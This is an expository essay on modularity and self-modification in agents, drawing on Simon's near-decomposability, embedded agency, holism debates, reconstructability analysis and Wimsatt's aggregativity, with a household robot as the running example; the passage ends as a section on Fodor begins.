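# Dividing an agent into parts: modularity, analysis and self-modification

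## Agents made of parts, and two ways of studying them

Modularity is the degree to which people can divide a complex system into parts and understand, test or replace each part separately. Engineers build modular programs, biologists look for modules in organisms, and philosophers have long argued over whether taking a thing apart is the right way to understand it. The same question arises for agents, which are systems that select actions in a way that an observer can describe as serving goals. Some agents can alter their own machinery. Such an agent needs to know how its parts work together, and it has to work this out using the machinery it may be about to alter.

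### A household robot

A robot that tidies a house might have control software with four units. A perception unit turns camera images into statements, such as that a cup is on the floor. A memory stores those statements. A planner reads the memory and generates plans, and an evaluator scores each plan, raising the score for a tidy floor and lowering it for a broken cup. The robot carries out the highest-scoring plan.

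Each unit is a subsystem, meaning any part of a system that someone singles out for study. The left wheel is also a subsystem, and the memory and the left wheel together form another if someone has a reason to study them that way. A partition divides a system into parts that do not overlap and that together make up the whole. The four units partition the control software, which an engineer could also partition by source file or by the chip on which each piece runs. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, an essay on what complex systems in nature and society have in common, Simon (1962) observed that scientists have some freedom over where to stop dividing. For certain purposes an astronomer treats a whole star as elementary, while one biologist stops at the cell and another at the protein molecule. Simon also noted that the mathematical idea of a partition covers only the division, and that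 describing a system requires the relations among its parts as well.

In the robot, those relations run through interfaces, the limited sets of signals through which one part affects another. For example, the planner passes a plan to the evaluator, which returns a score. A module is a subsystem that affects the rest only through a narrow interface, so that someone can study or replace it on its own. The evaluator is a module if it affects the other parts only through the score. Suppose, though, that it also deletes old entries from the memory to save space. The evaluator is still one unit in the diagram, but it is no longer a module, and an engineer who replaces it with a better scorer may find that the memory fills up within a week. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by Poole and Mackworth, defines a system as modular if it divides into modules that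 interact but that people can understand separately. It calls the structure hierarchical if those modules divide into smaller modules, down to simple components.

A self-model is an agent's own description of its parts and how they work together. For example, the robot's memory might record that the evaluator takes in a plan and returns a number, or that the perception unit tends to miss drinking glasses. Self-modification is when an agent changes its own code, structure, goals or way of reasoning. The robot could modify itself by installing a faster planner, which ideally would not change what it pursues, or by lowering the evaluator's penalty for broken cups, which would.

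### Agents outside the world and inside it

Much of the theory of rational action leaves no room for any of this. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) proposes AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. The agent and the environment take turns writing and reading symbols on shared tapes, and each has a work tape that the other cannot reach.

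Because the tape is private, nothing in the environment can damage the agent's reasoning, and none of the agent's actions can improve it. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists the inability to modify oneself among the framework's unrealistic assumptions, along with perfect memory and enormous computing resources. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents dualistic and give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, so he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

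Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she acts on. According to Demski and Garrabrant, agents like her have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those of the environment. The household robot is embedded too, since its memory chips are in the same house as the cups and a spilled drink can ruin the chips.

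Demski and Garrabrant remark that an agent can reason about and modify itself only because it is made of parts. They say little more about it, but the robot example shows why. The robot's planner is a program on a chip, like the dishwasher's timer, so what the robot knows about programs and chips applies to its own planner. It can therefore describe itself part by part, listing the evaluator, the memory and what passes between them. An agent without parts could describe only its outward behaviour. Self-modification also needs parts, because something has to change and something has to make the change. The planner can keep running while the robot installs a larger memory, and most of the old robot remains afterwards. An agent without parts could only stay as it was or be replaced by a different agent.

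To modify itself, an agent must also be able to act on its parts. Hutter describes a computable agent as a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose parts include a work tape and a table of rules. But nothing the machine writes on its output tape acts on those parts. Self-modification therefore depends as much on the agent's parts being similar to the rest of the world, the last item on Demski and Garrabrant's list, as on the agent having parts.

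The remark shows only that self-modification is possible. Every physical agent is made of transistors, cells or atoms, and that is enough to make it modifiable in a loose sense that includes damage. It does not follow that the agent has modules. Demski and Garrabrant ask how Emmy could be sure of changing herself only in ways that help, and of not altering her goals by mistake. They also trace some of her difficulties to her having parts. If the robot can work out from its planner's code that it will take the left corridor, then asking what would happen in the right corridor means imagining that code producing an output it never produces. Parts may also have aims that conflict with those of the whole.

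Others have drawn the same contrast and tried to make the embedded side precise. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a "Cartesian dualist perspective" omits the agent's dependence on its environment for resources, and the fact that an agent damaged by its environment will serve its goals less well. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend AIXI to agents whose hypotheses describe entire universes, including the agents themselves, so that they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, step by step. Both proposals put the agent inside its world, but neither needs to divide the agent into parts. For Meulemans and colleagues, a hypothesis succeeds if it predicts the right actions and percepts, whatever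 inner structure it assigns to the agent, and *The World Is Bigger!* characterises an agent's capabilities by its input-output behaviour. This may be enough to predict what the robot will do next, but it helps less when a robot is considering a new planner and has to know what the planner contributes and what depends on it.

### Three reductionist claims and their denials

Reductionists and holists have an older dispute about whether knowledge of the parts adds up to knowledge of the whole. Both labels cover several positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) separates ontological reduction (a claim about constitution), epistemic reduction (about explanation) and methodological reduction (about method), and notes that none of them straightforwardly entails another.

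The constitution claim holds that the whole consists entirely of its parts and their interactions. An organism's parts are molecules, and the robot's are hardware, stored code and signals. Ontological holism denies the claim, holding that some objects are not wholly composed of basic physical parts. Vitalists held a similar view about living things, which they thought were subject to forces outside physics and chemistry. Few people defend vitalism now, and the constitution claim is the default among biologists and philosophers. The claim is not in dispute for the robot, because its manufacturer has a list of its parts.

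The explanation claim adds that the parts and the laws they obey explain what the whole does. Suppose the robot never picks up black socks. A reductionist about explanation expects an account in terms of the units, such as that the perception unit misses dark objects on a dark carpet, so no black sock enters the memory and the planner never plans to pick one up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics* states two holist theses that deny the basis for such an account. Property holism holds that some objects have properties that the properties of their basic parts do not determine, and nomological holism holds that some objects obey laws that the laws of their basic parts do not determine. A milder opponent accepts that the parts determine everything about the whole but maintains that a good explanation needs concepts that a description of the parts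 does not contain.

These theses become trivial if every relation among the parts may count. The parts then determine the whole automatically, because one relation among the robot's units is that of jointly composing a robot that ignores black socks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's physics entry therefore admits only properties and relations that the parts have in themselves, regardless of what follows for the whole, though it notes that nobody has defined this restriction precisely. The robot's wiring and signal formats would count, and the relation about socks would not. What counts as a basic part also depends on the process under study. Hydrogen atoms are basic when hydrogen burns to form water, because they survive the process, but not in nuclear fusion, which they do not survive. By the same reasoning, the planner is a basic part for an owner who swaps whole units, but not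 when an update rewrites half of its code.

The evidence on the explanation claim is mixed. The physicist Steven Weinberg considered thermodynamics a clear success for it, with particles and forces explaining how heat behaves. The physics entry objects that the derivation also needs assumptions about probability that the laws of mechanics do not supply. In at least one sense, then, the laws of the whole go beyond those of the parts. In biology, many philosophers came to doubt that classical genetics could be deduced from molecular biology, and attention moved to the more modest aim of explaining particular higher-level features by lower-level ones. Neither case gives much reason to expect a mystery in the robot, but both suggest that explaining a whole by its parts usually requires extra assumptions, which should be stated explicitly.

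The method claim is that investigators should look for understanding at the level of the parts. A technician who follows it takes the robot to a workshop and tests each unit on a bench. Methodological holism is the view that investigators should look for principles that govern the behaviour of the whole. A technician who follows this view leaves the robot in the house for a month and notes that it returns to its charger whenever two doors are shut. Most of the current disagreement in the sciences seems to be about method. The physicist Anthony Leggett wrote that the most important advances in research on solids and liquids come from new concepts at the intermediate or macroscopic level, which one hopes will be compatible with the microscopic facts but which do not logically depend on them. The philosopher William Wimsatt has argued that research which only works downwards to the parts has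 systematic biases and overlooks relevant features.

A person can accept some of the three claims and reject others. Weinberg, for example, believed that chains of why-questions all lead down to the same fundamental laws, but he explicitly denied that scientific methods must converge in the same way.

### The pragmatic holist

Simon had put the combination into a phrase thirty years before Weinberg. He described a complex system, roughly, as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. The whole is more than the sum of the parts only in the practical sense that its properties are hard to infer, even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Hence "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist." Simon added a footnote stressing the word "pragmatic", so that nobody would think he was proposing a holism about what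 organisms are. He accepted the constitution claim and, in principle, the explanation claim, but treated the method claim as a question of how much effort the method takes.

Suppose each of the robot's four units comes in ten versions. If the merit of a version never depends on the other units, a buyer can learn everything necessary from forty bench tests. If it can depend on all of them in any way, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 complete robots to try. With ten units, the buyer would need 100 bench tests in the first case and would have 10 billion robots to try in the second. In both cases the robot consists of its parts and they determine how it behaves, but only in the first is it practical to use that fact to choose a robot. Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and Simon argued that many are nearly decomposable, with strong interactions inside the parts and weak ones between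 them.

Philosophers at first made little of the phrase. Wimsatt (1974), in *Complexity and Organization*, recalled that a decade earlier writers would admit such practical difficulties, then dismiss them as distractions on the way to conclusions about what is possible in principle. He thought the difficulties deserved study in their own right. The case for studying them is stronger for an embedded agent, because it has to make the inferences itself with limited time and memory. A program can contain a complete listing of its own source code and still be unable to tell, in the time available, what that code will do after an edit. The robot may be right that its parts determine its behaviour, but this does not help it if it cannot infer that behaviour before it installs the new planner.

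Software designers met the practical problem early and responded by choosing their parts carefully. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that takes lines of text, forms every version of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. One design has a module for each processing step. In the other, each module hides one design decision from the rest, so only the storage module depends on how the characters are laid out in memory. Changing that layout affects every module in the step-by-step design but only one in the other. The step-by-step design is also harder to read, because understanding its output module requires knowing something about how three other modules work.

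Parnas's example is one program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he called his verdict on readability a subjective judgment. But the example covers two of the benefits he expected from modules: people can study the system one module at a time, and they can change one module drastically without changing the others. His better design brought both benefits, but a design could bring one without the other. His programmers also stood outside the program they were changing, whereas the robot must use its current evaluator to score a plan to replace that evaluator. For any way of dividing an agent, we can therefore ask when the division helps an engineer or the agent itself to understand the agent, and when it lets the agent judge a change to one part without re-examining all the others.

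## Systems whose parts interact weakly

Parnas could choose his modules because he was writing the program himself. An investigator studying a system that already exists, such as a cell, a company or a second-hand robot, first has to find out whether it has parts that can be studied separately. Simon proposed listing the system's elements, estimating how strongly each one affects each of the others, and looking for groups whose elements interact strongly with each other but weakly with elements in other groups. If the groups don't interact at all, the system is decomposable and amounts to several separate systems. If they interact weakly, but too much to ignore, the system is nearly decomposable.

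In a rare gas, for instance, the molecules hardly affect one another, so a physicist can treat each one separately. In a denser gas they affect one another more, but over some range of densities the theory of independent molecules is still a good first approximation. A theory of nearly decomposable systems is the next, more accurate approximation.

### Two rooms and four cubicles

*Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) works out what near-decomposability implies for systems that change over time, and illustrates it with heat spreading through an imaginary building. The building's outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room will be almost equally warm after a few hours, while the rooms may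 still differ a good deal. After a few days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

A small version with four cubicles of equal size makes the arithmetic easy. Room A has cubicles A1 and A2, room B has B1 and B2, and only A2 and B1 share the wall between the rooms. The table gives the exchange rates, which are how many degrees per minute a cubicle warms or cools for each degree of difference between it and its neighbour.

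| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The large entries lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. Simon used ε (epsilon) for a small number that no entry outside the blocks exceeds. Here ε is 0.01.

Suppose A1 starts at 30 degrees, A2 at 20, B1 at 18 and B2 at 12. A1 cools at a rate equal to the difference between it and A2, and A2 warms at nearly the same rate, so the difference shrinks at twice its own size per minute:

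d(A1 − A2)/dt ≈ −2 (A1 − A2)

It therefore fades with a time constant of 1/2 = 0.5 minutes. (A time constant is the time in which a quantity falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value.) The gap between the rooms closes much more slowly. Heat crosses the shared wall at 0.01 times the difference between A2 and B1, which lowers the average of room A by half that amount per minute and raises the average of room B by the other half. Once each room is almost uniform, the difference between A2 and B1 is almost the same as the gap D between the two averages, so

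dD/dt ≈ −0.01 D

and D fades with a time constant of about 100 minutes. The exact solution of the four equations gives these temperatures:

| Minutes | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 15.2 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| 500 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Simon stated the general result as two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, which in the building means through their average temperatures. For example, if room B had started at 0 degrees throughout, room A would be at 24.6 degrees after three minutes instead of 24.9. If B1 and B2 had started with their temperatures swapped, the gap between the rooms at minute 100 would change by only about a hundredth of a degree.

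This is why one thermometer per room is enough after the first few minutes. Someone who knows only the temperatures of A1 and B2 at minute three, and that the gap closes at 1 per cent a minute, will predict a gap of 3.72 degrees at minute 100, compared with 3.73 from the full solution. In a building with 100 rooms of 100 cubicles each, the same shortcut would replace 10,000 readings with 100. In general, according to Simon and Ando, a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem.

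The approximation's accuracy depends on more than ε. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related it to the strongest coupling between blocks and to how strongly the parts within each block are coupled. If the partition inside room A insulated as well as the wall, ε would still be 0.01, but A1 and A2 would take about as long to reach the same temperature as the two rooms do, and one thermometer could not represent both. The approximation also fails if the wall is as thin as a partition. The temperature difference between the rooms then decays with a time constant of 1.7 minutes, which is too close to the 0.5 minutes within each room for each room to be uniform for long while the two still differ.

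### Why weak interaction might be common

Simon admitted that few imaginable systems have a matrix like this, but he thought many actual ones do. One reason is that the capacity for strong bonding tends to get used up. The hydrogen and oxygen in a water molecule use theirs on each other, which leaves only weaker forces between the molecule and its surroundings. Covalent bonds, the strong kind, have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 for a hydrogen bond. Setting ε just below the strength of a covalent bond therefore divides the matter into molecules. People have a similar limit, since they can hold only one conversation at a time.

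His other reason is about how complex things form. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts and whose customers keep interrupting them with telephone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he takes a call he loses only his work on the subassembly he is putting together.

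Suppose the chance of a call is 0.01 for each part added. Tempus then gets through a whole watch without a call with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora gets through a subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. Tempus therefore needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Each interruption costs him about 100 parts' work and costs Hora about 5, which is a ratio of 20. Against this, Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch and Tempus only one. Simon multiplied these ratios,

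20,000 × 20 ÷ 111 ≈ 4,000

and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

The figure is rough because Simon counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten run to completion and take ten parts. Counted step by step, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts for each finished watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio nearer 2,000. The result also depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. With one call per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. With no calls he is slightly faster, because he has 1,000 pieces to fit and Hora has 1,110. The calculation also assumes that a finished subassembly never comes apart and that an unfinished one always does when work is interrupted.

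Simon applied the story to evolution without taking the number seriously. He concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, so hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to appear. He left open to what extent hierarchies also seem common because people have trouble understanding other complex forms.

The argument proves little about minds, because it concerns how quickly a system can be built, and parts that were stable before assembly may interact strongly afterwards. In a finished watch, wheels from different subassemblies turn together, and none of them keeps time alone. A brain could likewise have evolved from older parts that once worked independently but now depend on each other constantly. To find out, an investigator would have to measure how strongly the parts of the brain interact now.

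### A memory that every part uses

Parts of the household robot fit the pattern well. Its wheel controllers might correct the motors two hundred times a second, while the planner receives a report every few seconds, such as that the robot has reached the sofa. The fast changes stay inside the controllers, and the planner depends only on their overall result.

But if the designers let every unit read and write to the memory, which is convenient when they want to add features, the memory's row and column in a matrix of the robot's interactions will be full of large entries. No reordering of the units will gather those entries into small blocks.

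Simon found this pattern in economics. A commodity's price depends mostly on a few other prices and quantities, because the strong links follow the flow of raw materials and half-finished goods between industries. Consumption is the exception because it has strong links to most other sectors, and Simon wrote that the idea of decomposability needed to change slightly to accommodate it.

Such an exception can have a large effect. Suppose the building also has a stairwell, the same size as a cubicle, that exchanges heat with all four cubicles at rate 1. The wall between the rooms is as thick as before, but the temperature difference between them now fades with a time constant of about 1 minute instead of 100. Differences inside a room fade with a time constant of about a third of a minute, so there is no longer a period of an hour or more when each room has settled but the building has not.

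An analyst can still make progress by treating the stairwell separately. If someone holds it at a fixed temperature, events in room A again have very little effect on room B. An engineer could do something similar with the robot by recording what the memory held over a day and replaying it to the planner on a bench. This is a good way to learn what the planner does with a given memory, but a poor way to predict what will happen after the owner installs a new planner, which would steer the robot along different routes, so that the camera would record different scenes and the memory would fill with different entries.

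The heat example is also simpler than most because it is linear. Doubling the temperature difference doubles the heat flow, so a small exchange rate guarantees a small effect in the short run. Signals between programs need not be linear. A few bytes that stand for "child on the floor" should stop every plan at once. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, agreed that complex systems have a hierarchical structure, but thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that the connections cutting across the hierarchy matter less, since they are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. His alternative, that complex systems are decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time, is too vague to use as a test. But his objection seems right, and for the robot it means that the amount of traffic between two units is a poor guide to how much one depends on the other.

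### Interfaces between mind, body and world

In *Mind embodied and embedded*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1995) applied Simon's ideas to the division between mind, body and world, which most people take for granted. Haugeland's components are much like modules, since they affect each other only through interfaces, and he required these interactions to be well defined, reliable and relatively simple.

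Parts form one component because they interact closely, not because they are near each other in space. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher give the example of a university's philosophy department. Its offices may be in different buildings, but they form one component because the people in them constantly meet and write to each other. When they decide whom to hire, they exchange a great deal of information but send the dean only a short report. In Haugeland's terms, they interact with each other at high bandwidth and with the dean at low bandwidth.

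Haugeland suggested, in the version of the essay in his collection *Having Thought*, that the nerves running to the fingers carry high-bandwidth traffic with no simple, well-defined structure. If he is right, these nerves are not the interface they would be if the mind decided what to do and sent the fingers simple instructions, as people often assume. The test that separates the department from the dean would then not separate the mind from the fingers, and the two would be one closely knit unit.

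He extended the argument to the world outside the body. If an ant's path across a beach depends at every step on the details of the sand, understanding the path requires treating the ant and the beach as a unit. His best-known example is driving from Berkeley to San Jose, which he does by picking the right interstate, staying on it and getting off at the end. The road replaces a map he would otherwise have to remember, so he counted it as part of his ability to get there.

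Haugeland meant this to apply case by case. He made no such claim about the liver or the intestines, and he held that what one is trying to understand determines which close interactions matter.

The philosopher Andy Clark, who is sympathetic to much of this, agrees that the kind of interaction marks an interface but denies that the interaction has to be simple. Shores (2013) summarizes his reply. For Clark, an interface is a regulated point of contact between parts that someone can tune or replace independently. The cable from the robot's camera carries millions of numbers a second, but the owner can fit a different camera as long as the plug and the image format match. For replacing parts, Clark's criterion looks like the better one. It also clarifies what a narrow interface has to be, since a fixed format can limit the signals even when there are many of them. But a busy interface does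 not offer Simon and Ando's shortcut. Any patch of the image might contain the cup, so the average brightness cannot stand in for the image as the average temperature did for a room. Haugeland's argument does not settle whether nerve signals follow a fixed format, which is a question for physiology.

Other critics reject the inference that whatever interacts strongly with a mind is part of it. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but the expansion does not extend into the room. They are willing to grant that a person and a tool form a cognitive system, but this does not mean that thinking goes on in every part of it, just as the electrical processes in a thermostat are not themselves air-conditioning. They add that reaching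 a destination does not in itself require thought, since a cloud can blow to San Jose.

Adams and Maher answer that Haugeland claimed the driver and the road together make up a third thing, not that the road becomes part of the driver. His argument relied on the road doing the job of an inner map as well as on the intensity of the interaction. Aizawa, in *Haugeland's Argument* (2012), doubts that interaction always produces a third thing, and asks whether chewing gum and the shoe it is stuck to make one up. The two sides disagree less about thinking itself than they seem to, since Adams and Maher concede that a bungee jumper and the cord are tightly coupled and that none of the jumper's thinking takes place in the cord.

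Someone who wants to predict the driver's behaviour can ask whether the model must include the road without deciding where the thinking happens. Haugeland has a strong case that it must. Adams and Maher compare him with an imaginary traveller who has memorised every step and turn. If workmen add a bend to the road, Haugeland will follow it, but the traveller will walk off the road. A model of Haugeland's decisions therefore has to include the road, unlike a model of the traveller's.

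Things can also be grouped together for reasons other than strong interaction. Aizawa points out in *Haugeland on Systems* that textbooks describe a muscular system, although the muscles that turn the eye have no interface with those of the calf. A common function and a common mechanism seem to unite them. Marcin Miłkowski replied that two mobile phones also have those in common but do not form a system. The textbook grouping is useful because what a physiologist learns about one muscle often holds for others. However, it does not show whether damage to one muscle will affect another, which Simon's matrix was meant to do.

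An agent's close involvement with the world can even make its work easier to divide. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill wanted to describe agents without isolating them from their surroundings or treating the two as "one big machine". They used Simon's rooms as a model for tasks. In an ordinary kitchen, people do different jobs in different places, at different times and with different materials. A screwdriver can be used for something else as soon as the screw is in. People can see whether the eggs are broken, so they don't have to remember. Such arrangements let an agent make most decisions one at a time, without checking for conflicts with all the others.

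The exceptions are shared things that stay occupied, such as stove burners and mixing bowls, and people mostly handle these by owning enough of them. Much of the independence between a robot's tasks may therefore come from how the house is stocked and kept. If the family stopped putting things back, the same robot with the same four units would have to plan its tasks together.

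## Properties that cannot be found by studying parts separately

A matrix like Simon's has one entry for each pair of elements. An investigator who fills it in by observing how pairs vary together will miss any relation among three elements that does not show up in any pair. Such relations exist, and the simplest provides the strongest exact case for holism about method.

### A lamp with two switches

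A staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and another downstairs. Let X be the position of the upstairs switch and Y the position of the downstairs one, each either 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 when the lamp is on. The wiring lights the lamp when X and Y differ. Suppose people use the stairs so often that, at a random moment, each switch is equally likely to be in either position, whatever the position of the other. Four combinations then occur equally often:

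| Upstairs switch X | Downstairs switch Y | Lamp Z | Probability |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Someone who records only the upstairs switch and the lamp sees 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, as they would with two coin tosses. The same is true of the downstairs switch and the lamp, and of the two switches. Yet anyone who knows two of the three values can work out the third.

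Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, gives the size of this hidden relation. For N equally likely outcomes, it is log₂ N bits, so each element alone has log₂ 2 = 1 bit and each pair has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Three independent elements would have eight equally likely combinations and log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Because of the wiring, the lamp and its switches have only four combinations and therefore 2 bits, one fewer than if they were independent.

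No study of single elements or pairs can find that bit, however many observations it uses, because the tables for every element and every pair are identical to those for three coins. In larger systems, even studying all but one of the elements together can miss a relation. If someone tosses nine coins and writes down a tenth value, 1 for an odd number of heads and 0 for an even number, any nine of the ten values look independent. *Wholes and Parts in General Systems Methodology* (Zwick, 2001) compares the three-element relation to Borromean rings, three linked rings that all separate if any one is removed.

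An experimenter can learn more than an observer by taping the downstairs switch in place. The lamp then changes every time someone flips the upstairs switch, so the experimenter can find which upstairs position turns it on. But taping the downstairs switch brings the third element into the study, and taping it in the other position reverses the result. An experimenter who didn't know about the downstairs switch would find a rule that held only until someone flipped that switch.

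The relation is also completely hidden only if each switch is in each position exactly half the time. If the downstairs switch is in position 1 nine times out of ten, the upstairs switch and the lamp disagree nine times out of ten, and their table alone gives 0.53 of the 1 bit. Cryptographers create this balance on purpose. In a one-time pad, they combine each bit of a message with a random key bit the way the lamp's circuit combines the two switches, so an eavesdropper who sees only the result learns nothing about the message.

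The lamp example shows that studying parts one or two at a time can fail to reveal how they work together, however long the study lasts. This is compatible with reductionism about constitution and explanation, since an electrician with the wiring diagram can explain the lamp completely by its parts and their connections.

### Rebuilding the whole from its projections

Most systems lie somewhere between the three coins and the lamp, and reconstructability analysis is a way to find out where. It grew out of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's constraint analysis, which breaks a whole system's constraint into constraints on smaller sets of its variables (Krippendorff, *Constraint Analysis*). Ashby worked with lists of possible combinations, and later researchers extended the method to probabilities. Krippendorff's *Reconstructability* associates the formal version and the name with George Klir.

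A projection is what remains of the data when an investigator ignores some of the variables. The investigator keeps a few projections, builds the most uncertain model of the whole that agrees with them, and compares it with the original data. If the two match, those projections contain all the information in the data.

Zwick's first example is a list of five combinations of three yes-or-no variables, which could describe the household robot. Let A be whether the camera sees a cup, B whether the memory lists one, and C whether the planner sets fetching it as the goal. The memory lists every cup the camera sees, and sometimes one that is now out of view. The planner sets this goal only for listed cups, and sometimes sets a more urgent one instead. The possible combinations of A, B and C are then 000, 010, 011, 110 and 111. The table shows how many combinations are consistent with certain projections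 alone. For the lamp, A and B are the switches and C is the lamp.

| Projections kept | Robot | Lamp |
|--|--|--|
| ABC (the full data) | 5 | 4 |
| AB, BC and AC | 5 | 8 |
| AB and BC | 5 | 8 |
| AB and AC | 6 | 8 |
| A, B and C separately | 8 | 8 |

An investigator can study the robot's camera with its memory, then its memory with its planner, without losing any information. If the second study covers the camera and the planner instead, the results allow a combination that never occurs, in which the planner targets a cup that the memory doesn't list. For the lamp, even studying all three pairs doesn't rule out any combination.

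The method turns this into a score between 0 and 1. If U is the uncertainty, here log₂ of the number of combinations, then

information retained = 1 − (U of the model − U of the data) ÷ (U of the separate variables − U of the data)

For the robot, AB and BC score 1, while AB and AC score 1 − 0.263/0.678 = 0.61. For the lamp, every model simpler than the full data scores 0. In Zwick's other example, which uses probabilities from a table of 1,478 cases, two overlapping pairs together retain 0.978 of the information, and the better pair alone retains 0.826. So an investigator can measure how much of a particular whole a particular division loses, instead of arguing about whether wholes in general exceed their parts.

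The same measure restates near-decomposability without the linear equations of the heat example. Write T(A:B) for the constraint between A and B, which is the uncertainty they would have if they were independent minus the uncertainty they actually have. For four variables in two groups, AB and CD,

T(A:B:C:D) = T(AB:CD) + T(A:B) + T(C:D)

The system is nearly decomposable if the first term on the right, the constraint between the groups, is small compared with the other two, the constraints within each group.

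A high score can still be misleading, because it is an average over everything that happens. If the robot finds a child on the floor in one check out of 10,000, the check's result has an entropy of only about 0.0015 bits. A model that leaves out the connection between the check and the motors therefore loses at most that much information and still scores very well. Zwick describes a refinement that helps with this by letting the investigator keep single combinations, such as "child present, motors stopped", as parts instead of whole tables.

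The number of possible models is a further difficulty. Three variables allow 9 models, four allow 114, five allow 6,894 and six allow 7,785,062. Researchers therefore search selectively, often starting with simple models and extending the promising ones. In the lamp example, no pair of variables looks promising, so such a search is likely to stop before it tests all three together.

### When a whole is only a sum

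Reconstructability analysis starts from data on a whole system. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, started instead from a single property, such as a robot's weight or its skill at tidying, and asked when it is nothing more than the sum of what the parts contribute. He gave four conditions:

1. The property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or exchanges them for others of the same kind.
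2. Adding or removing parts changes the property only in amount.
3. The property stays the same when someone takes the system apart into groups of parts and puts it back together.
4. The parts do not help or hinder each other in producing the property.

Wimsatt accepted that the conditions may not be fully independent. Mass meets all of them however one divides the object, but volume does not, because salt and water take up less room once the salt dissolves. The four subunits of a haemoglobin molecule violate the last condition because they take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would apart.

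Wimsatt counts some properties as aggregative even when the parts' contributions multiply instead of adding. For example, three ideal amplifiers in a row that multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5 multiply it by 30 in total, whatever their order. But this result depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Real amplifiers distort signals that are too weak or too strong, so their order matters, and connecting some of them side by side also changes the total. Wimsatt thought such oversights were almost the rule in work on complex systems. In his view, researchers look for a division that makes a property behave like a sum, find one that works under special conditions, and then forget the conditions.

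His example from ecology shows how an equation can encourage this. One standard formula for an organism's fitness in a mixed environment averages its fitness in each kind of patch, and another multiplies them. Neither includes how the patches are arranged. On a chessboard with half its squares at 0 °C and half at 50 °C, a fruit fly could cross comfortably if the squares were 10 millimetres wide, because its body would average out the temperatures, but it would die or suffer badly if they were 10 metres wide. The proportions are the same in both cases, so fitness must also depend on the arrangement, even though each formula looks aggregative.

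The lamp meets the first three of Wimsatt's conditions. Swapping the switches changes nothing, an electrician can add a third switch that works in the same way, and the switches can be grouped in any order. It fails the fourth, at least on an ordinary reading, because whether flipping one switch turns the lamp on or off depends on the other. So someone who knows the rule can easily calculate a property from the parts, even if it is impossible to discover by studying them separately. The robot's manufacturer can calculate such a property from the wiring diagram, but a robot that has to work out its own structure from its behaviour may be unable to discover it by studying its parts separately.

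Wimsatt calls a property emergent when it fails any of the conditions, so by his definition emergence is common and not mysterious. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor form an oscillator when connected properly to a voltage source. None of them oscillates alone, but a theory of the circuit predicts the frequency from their properties. The ecologist Richard Levins called such systems composed, because an engineer can specify each part fully in isolation and then work out what the arrangement does. He contrasted them with evolved systems, whose parts have developed together and may not be clearly separable. Whether the human mind is more like a circuit or an evolved system is still in dispute.

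### Fodor on the limits of modularity

The best-known argument that part of the mind is hard to divide comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor thought that perception and language consist largely of modules, and that a module's most important feature is informational encapsulation, which means it can use only its inputs and whatever it stores itself. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system does not have access to the measurement.

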